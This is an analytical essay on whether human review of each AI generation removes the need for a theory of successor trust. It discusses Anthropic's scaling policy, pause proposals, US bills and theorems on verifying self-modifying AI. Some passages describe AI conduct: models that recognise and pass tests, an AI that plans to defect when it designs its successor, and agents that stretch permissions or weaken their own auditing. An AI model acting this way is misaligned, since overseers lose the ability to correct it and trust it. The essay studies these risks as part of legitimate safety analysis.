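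Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. On 18 November 2026, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories, who include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite the dropped commitment.

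Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but a company could use it to excuse almost any failed check, because it nearly always has competitors close behind. The critics are right that a rule isn't binding if the company it restrains can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient, and Anthropic's board can still change the policy after consulting the trust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why an industry in such a race should regulate itself at all.

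### Before release or before internal use

Because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, the checking reply needs a check before internal use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review before internal deployment. The public may hear about a model much later. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, and it could make that determination some time after the model began work. If a new generation arrived every six weeks, the analysis could appear when the next model was almost ready. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

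In November 2026, Anthropic added a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the wait could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Amodei presents this and other voluntary steps as a start, and hopes to formalise them over time (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He wants legislation to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen.

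A 14-day wait is about long enough for METR to measure one model's time horizon. A twelve-week review would fit into 90 days but not into 60. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip, so a 60-day wait could end before a problem of that kind came to light. More importantly, unless the company also decides what result would keep a model out of use, the model can start work when the wait ends, whatever reviewers have found.

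A wait could still prevent self-improvement from speeding up without limit. In the earlier example, where the intervals between generations start at six months and shrink by 30 per cent each time, the first ten intervals take about 19 months. If no interval could be shorter than three months, they would take about 34 months.

That calculation assumes that building each model requires help from the one just before it. The company can keep working with older models during the wait, so the actual delay is smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project.

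| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer wait are generous because they are based on applying it to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by upgrading in many small steps.

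Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that the company moved the start from November to January because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, adds that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. More than 100 staff are moving to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

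This comes close to a failed check that stopped the next generation, but Anthropic both set the standard and will judge whether it has met it. The rest of its research continues, which may be why Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors did not punish this delay.

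### Slowing down if competitors do

Anthropic's current policy promises a delay in two situations. If the company has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back as needed to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its close competitors can already make such a case, it will hold back until its own protections are at least as good. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to if a close competitor has weak protections. That situation is likely, since, according to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

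In June 2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company could begin immediately but would mostly change which developer was ahead. A joint pause would need several companies in more than one country to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

They would also have to verify that nobody was cheating. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips they use have many other purposes. Suppose a company that secretly continues gains G if nobody notices and loses L if somebody does, and let d be the chance of detection. Cheating doesn't pay if

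d > G ÷ (G + L).

If the lead is worth nine times as much as the penalty, inspectors have to catch more than 90 per cent of cheats. Heavier penalties would lower that figure, but only if the company believes somebody will enforce them. Anthropic cites the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that verification can work for a complex technology, but adds that such systems took decades to build.

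### What Congress might require

A law could force a company to act on a check it wanted to ignore. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, unlike an earlier Senate draft that Stan described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

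Under the revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the government could block a model, but companies would have no binding federal safety standards to meet beforehand. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but by then the model may already have helped build its successor.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had also called for legislation requiring independent monitors in all companies. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and at one generation every three months, six more generations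 would arrive by then.

A limit on growth would make takeoff speed partly a political choice. In the earlier example, limiting capability to one doubling every four months, instead of every two weeks, would leave time to review every generation. But the regulator would need a measure of capability that still worked on the newest models, and companies could try to keep the measured figure low while other abilities grew. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. That would be easier to measure, though better algorithms could still speed up progress within the limit.

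Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as releases, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees, but thinks disputes over these decisions are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. A regulator would therefore also have trouble setting a clear criterion in advance, though it would have less financial interest in approving the model.

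Competition law makes it harder for companies to agree to slow down. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. A legal limit would avoid much of this difficulty because each company would be obeying a statute instead of making a deal with its rivals.

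An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei estimates that the American lead over them is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies stopped all development for each twelve-week review, a six-month lead would cover two reviews and a twelve-month lead would cover four. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he thinks even one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If that failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

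## Whether human oversight removes the problem of trust or moves it

Even if all six premises hold, from gradual steps to companies dropping any model that fails, the checking reply works only if it follows that no agent needs a theory of successor trust. Human checks remove one part of the original problem, but people still have to rely on a mind whose decisions they can't predict.

### What disappears when people do the checking

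The Löbian obstacle disappears if people decide whether to use a new model, because it concerns agents that act only on proofs, and people can act on weaker evidence. An engineer who has seen a colleague's earlier work can be fairly sure the colleague reasons soundly, and can rely on them to check a calculation without proving it. The old model therefore doesn't need to be able to prove its successor safe.

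An AI that reasons with probabilities may also escape the obstacle, so avoiding it may not depend entirely on human checks. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) attribute this observation to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski has since lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, he explains in a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of his research project. He thinks results about probabilities can be strong enough, and their solutions look less suspicious to him.

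The assumptions are demanding, though. In the most realistic of the three main theorems, each self-modification changes only one of the agent's decisions and can't trigger further modifications. The agent must also know how good its best choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues expect that researchers can loosen the limits on self-modification but not remove them. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

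### What people still have to take on trust

Human checks do not remove Vingean uncertainty, which affects people as much as machines because it comes from a difference in ability, not from formal proof. A reader of Arbital's entry *Vinge's Principle* objected that somebody with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand. That is true in principle, and people do something similar when they run a new model on a test, but they learn what it does only in the situations they thought to test.

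Reviewers of a trained model did not write the rules it uses to make decisions, so they have to rely mainly on its record. Deep Blue's programmers had a better basis for their confidence, as Yudkowsky notes, because they knew how it searched for its moves.

The premises include a verifier whose verdicts are right, but people can act on those verdicts only if they have reason to believe them. The entry on trust in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone trustworthy, from justified trust. If the premises hold, trust in an approved model is well-grounded. For that trust to be justified, people also need good reasons to think that their reviewers can recognise an unsafe model and that the approved model's behaviour in tests will carry over to use.

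Those reasons would establish whether people can trust one model, whereas a theory of successor trust would establish this for every model. The inference therefore holds only in a weak form, which is that people can do without a general theory if they can find good enough reasons for each model separately.

Demski considers this the central question. He and his co-authors say that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. In this sense, an AI can trust its successor. It can also trust people, in which case it has no wish to interfere when they try to change it or shut it down. People can also trust an AI, and whether they should depends on whether people who built AIs according to a particular proposal would have reason to wish they had built them differently. Demski and his co-authors call people's trust in AI perhaps even more important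 than trust between AIs. If they are right, the theorists' question still applies when people take over the checking, because those people are now the agents deciding whether to trust the AI.

How much trust people need depends on what they hand over. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, begin with a person and an adviser who have the same values. They ask when the person should be willing to let the adviser make any decision whatever. Let A(X) be the value that the adviser expects some quantity X to have, and let E stand for the person's own expectation. Handing over every decision is rational exactly when

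E[X | A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. In words, whenever the person learns that the adviser expects a plan to be worth at least t, the person must come to expect at least t as well. If the adviser's values may differ from the person's, handing over every decision also requires near-perfect agreement about values.

People can hand over a limited kind of decision on much easier terms. They let financial advisers invest for them despite fees they would prefer not to pay. Suppose an AI gets 15 more decisions in a hundred right than a person would, and each right decision is worth one unit. In a share m of its decisions, however, it pursues aims of its own, at a cost of L units each time. Delegating pays if

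0.15 > mL.

Delegating is worthwhile as long as m is below 7.5 per cent if a misaligned decision loses two units, but m has to be below 0.015 per cent if it loses a thousand.

Letting a model help build its successor is closer to the high-stakes case. Herrmann and colleagues point out that a capable agent also faces decisions that people would not have faced, because it has options that people lack. Anyone who approves the agent also accepts the choices it makes in those decisions, with little evidence about what it will choose.

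### Where the regress of checkers can stop

If people use model 2 to examine model 3, they need a reason to trust model 2. If the reason is that model 1 examined it, the same question arises about model 1. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how such a chain can go wrong. He imagined a compiler that adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program, and copies this behavior into each new version of itself that it compiles. People could read the source code of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong, because each compiler would pass the fault directly to the next.

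People can try to end the regress in four places.

| Stopping point | What it can certify | What it cannot certify |
|---|---|---|
| People | That a result is what they wanted, if they understand it | Work they can't follow |
| A small fixed program | That an exact claim follows from stated assumptions | That the claim matters or the assumptions are true |
| Several independent checkers | That any fault in an approved model got past all of them | That they don't share a blind spot |
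| A theory of successor trust | That every successor of a certain kind is reliable | That a particular successor is of that kind |

A chain of checks can reasonably end with people when the question is what they want. If they understand a result and say it isn't what they meant, no one else has to confirm their judgment. But their judgment doesn't settle whether a long safety analysis is sound, because they can be wrong about that like any other checker.

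A small program that never changes ends the regress more cleanly than a model acting as verifier, because people can inspect the program once and use it for every later generation, whereas they have to examine each new model that takes over as verifier. But the program can only check exact claims. Demski ran into this limit in 2026, when he and Anson Berns had Claude prove theorems about trust and verify them with the proof assistant Lean. In *what comes with cheap math*, he reports that they several times found big gaps between what Claude claimed and what Lean had verified. Even without such gaps, it is easy to make a theorem provable by adding assumptions, and Lean can't check whether a model of the world is a good one. Demski therefore thinks human discernment is still the bottleneck.

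Several checkers can catch faults that one would miss. Programmers can expose Thompson's trick by rebuilding the compiler with an unrelated one and comparing the results. A contributor to the discussion in *how might we safely pass the buck to ai* suggests a similar approach for AI, using a varied population of simulated copies of Yudkowsky. The copies would probably fail in slightly different ways and could notice and repair one another's failures, though the contributor isn't sure they would manage it. Copies of one person would presumably share many of that person's mistakes, and today's leading models often make the same errors even when different companies built them.

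A theory would let people approve a whole class of successors with one argument. They would still have to confirm that a real model met the theory's assumptions, and this regress would end at those assumptions. In *Abram Demski*, a page for prospective research fellows, Demski says it is impossible to prove absolute safety without assumptions. He wants researchers to state their assumptions and connect them rigorously to the conclusion.

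Demski's current work does this with logical induction, a mathematical model of a reasoner that keeps improving its estimates of statements it hasn't had time to settle. One such reasoner represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and another represents the progress of AI. Demski asks when the first should trust the second. The results so far don't cover self-fulfilling predictions. They also deal only with giving an AI the right goal, not with whether it would adopt that goal.

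### A theorem about chains of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no chain of AI supervisors can certify that a general AI will remain safe. The argument builds on Rice's theorem of 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

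The reason is that such an algorithm would also reveal whether any given program X ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. Suppose programs that never produce output lack the property. Someone could write a new program that first runs X and then, if X finishes, behaves exactly like a program known to have the property. If X never finishes, the new program never produces output, so it has the property exactly when X finishes.

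Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to programs that modify themselves, under these conditions:

1. Safety is a property of what a program computes. Some programs have it, and a program that never produces any output lacks it.
2. A fixed rule turns every program into its successor. A computer can always carry out the rule, and what the successor computes depends only on what the old program computes, whatever its code looks like.
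3. The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and it turns the program that never produces output into another unsafe program.

No algorithm can then decide, for every program, whether the next self-modification will leave its safety status unchanged. Keeping the same status is a property that depends on what a program computes. By the third condition, some programs have this property and others lack it, so Rice's theorem applies again. The proof counts a program that never does anything as unsafe, which seems odd, but it also works if such programs count as safe and the rule keeps them safe.

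The theorem about supervisors concerns a tower in which each AI checks the one below. A supervisor that can inspect only part of an AI's behaviour may miss a violation in the rest. Gumbau Mezquita infers that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the AI it checks, meaning that it can carry out any computation. If the supervisor also modifies itself by a rule like the one described earlier, no algorithm can guarantee in advance that it will remain a good supervisor. Another supervisor on top would have the same problem, so a tower of any height has an uncertified AI at the top.

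### What the theorem leaves open

Reviewers only need to judge the model in front of them, so they don't need a method that works for every program. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about alignment but also notes that results ruling out such a general method concern the worst case, and don't imply that every restricted system or every safety property is hard to verify.

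A simple example meets all three conditions. In this example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input. Each successor first runs the old program on the input 0. If the answer is 0, the successor never answers anything. Otherwise, it adds one to each of the old program's answers. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. But if a program answers 1 to every input, its successor always answers 2, the next always answers 3, and so on. It is easy to prove that every program in this line is safe, even though each behaves differently from the last.

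Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. The example shows that this conclusion is too strong. The theorem rules out a universal method of certification, but there may still be proofs for particular lines of successors.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a verifier that can answer "not sure". Such a verifier can approve only the models it has good grounds to call safe and reject the rest. Some of the rejected models will be safe, but a company can tolerate that if enough others pass.

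The theorem is also about certifying a change before it happens, whereas people at a human checkpoint examine a model after the company has built it and before anyone uses it. The tower argument requires a supervisor that modifies itself, but people can keep both the new model and the model that helps them check it unchanged during the check. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can in principle verify one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, but warns that this may take far too long. Even chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions. As one safeguard, the paper considers halting a system after each change until it passes a new check, which would make the system less available.

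*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) draws on similar theorems to recommend building AI with guarantees from the ground up instead of trying to align an arbitrary AI afterwards. A developer who did this could choose a design that people can verify. AI companies mostly train a model first and then look for problems, so their reviewers can't count on getting a model that is easy to verify.

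Another of Gumbau Mezquita's results is closer to what reviewers actually do. If they approve any model that behaves well in a finite list of cases, some possible series of unsafe models would pass every check, because each behaves well in those cases and badly elsewhere. Gumbau Mezquita grants that whether a particular system ever develops this way is an empirical question. The danger is greatest with a model that can recognise tests and acts to pass them, because it could do so without access to the list.

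### Successor decisions between checks

Even if people check every generation, an AI agent makes many smaller decisions about what to trust while it works. It hands tasks to copies of itself, stores notes that will guide its later behaviour, or trains a small model to sort data. Each time, it relies on future decisions it can't fully predict. A copy has the same weights but may have different instructions and information. A small model has new weights, and if it only assists the approved model, the company may never count it as a generation or review it.

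Demski's theory applies directly to an agent's notes to itself, because it treats the agent now and the agent later as separate parties, one of which may not trust the other. His work with Hsia and Rapoport assumed that self-modifying actions form a distinct class with known effects. According to *understanding trust project update*, a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, instead assumes that every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. This is more realistic, but it seems to make the reviewers' task harder, since they can't simply list the actions that change an agent and check those.

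There also comes to be too much material for people to review. Suppose a company runs a thousand agents, each of which stores ten lasting notes a day, and holds a checkpoint every 90 days. The agents store 900,000 notes between checkpoints. Spending one minute on each note would take 15,000 hours, or about 30 people working full time for the whole 90 days.

Most of the notes will be harmless, but people can't always tell from their content which ones matter. Pu and colleagues cite a survey that found risks can arise when a system extends the lifetime, authority or scope of information that was legitimate at first. For example, an agent might store permission to skip a confirmation step during one urgent repair, and later treat it as permission to always skip the step. Pu and colleagues also warn that if a system can revise its own auditing or rollback procedures, later changes may weaken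 the oversight that people rely on to correct it.

A company could erase all memories at each checkpoint, forbid agents to train models, or have a fixed program block any change outside a short list, but the agents would then be less useful. If it lets agents make these decisions, they need some way to make them well, and the claim that no agent needs a theory is weakest here. Christiano would reply that an agent with good judgement can assess a copy or a small model as it assesses anything else. He may be right, but reviewers would then have to test that judgement specifically, by watching what the agent delegates, stores and trains over a long period, as well as testing how well it answers questions.

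Some researchers would hand such decisions to AI on purpose. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting AIs, and later their successors, manage the risks from AI while people keep control of long-term decisions about values. It describes a hoped-for "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AIs given this role work to make later deference safer. People would need good grounds for trusting those first AIs, because an AI could behave well until it had the chance to design its successor. The contributor who proposed the simulated Yudkowskys also imagines such an AI, which does six-month tasks faithfully but plans to defect once it is asked to design its successor. The contributor thinks people might be able to detect that plan in the AI's thoughts.

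### Why moving the problem can be progress

Supporters of human checks can accept that oversight moves the problem of trust from future models to the people and procedures that check them. They can still defend oversight because there is much better evidence about those people and procedures. A company can observe how many planted faults its reviewers catch, how often they disagree, and what its managers did the last time a model failed, while nobody can observe how a model ten generations from now will behave. Organisations also have long experience in assessing people and procedures.

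People often trust institutions on this kind of evidence. Few depositors could say in general when they are justified in relying on a bank whose decisions they can't predict. They rely on its record, on auditors and on deposit insurance. Societies developed many of these protections after banks failed. People also trust friends and colleagues without a formal theory, often with good reason.

The comparison works less well for a model far more capable than its reviewers. Auditors are roughly as clever as the bankers they audit, and people survive a bank failure and can write better rules afterward. Agents can also distort the evidence about themselves. In an earlier outline of his research, Demski noted that intelligent agents can break otherwise robust patterns, often deliberately. A banker who knows which accounts the auditors will open can keep those accounts in order and steal from the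 others.

These differences count mainly against the strong form of the reply, in which nobody ever needs a theory. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* sets a more modest aim. By his definition, people can solve the problem without being able to scale safely to ever more superintelligent AI, and they can also give up some of AI's benefits for safety. A company that accepted this could stop at models its reviewers could still judge. Up to that point, the evidence about its reviewers would apply directly to the models they had to check.

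A theory of successor trust would also move the problem rather than remove it. Even if the theory were complete, people would still have to check whether a trained model met its assumptions, probably with tests, reviewers and trusted tools. Demski himself says in *Seeking Collaborators* that the theory has a long way to go before people can use it for concrete advice on real problems. A company that must decide this year about its next model can measure how well its reviewers find faults, but it can't yet use the theory to make that decision.
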